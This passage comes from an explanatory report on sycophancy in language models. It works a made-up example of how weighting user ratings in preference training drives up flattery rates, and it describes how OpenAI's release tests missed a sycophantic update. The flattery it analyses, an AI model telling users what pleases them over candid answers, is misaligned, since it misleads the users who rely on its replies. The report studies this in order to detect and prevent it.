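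A made-up example shows how a modest change in the mixture could have a large effect. Suppose that the main signal scores a flattering reply one point below a candid one, while users' ratings score it two points above. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery gains

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

points. Now apply the formula for preference training that Shapira and her co-authors used, with a strength β of 5 and a model that initially flatters users 20% of the time. At weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the trained model flatters them 3%, 13%, 40% and 75% of the time. The curve has no break in it, but a developer who moved from 0.2 to 0.5 in one update would release a model with a very different manner.

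OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. One way to catch such a change would be to compare the old and new versions trait by trait, as Feedback Forensics does.

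The published accounts don't show how sycophancy developed during training. Users saw only finished versions of the model, so even a trait that grew gradually over thousands of training steps would have seemed to appear suddenly.
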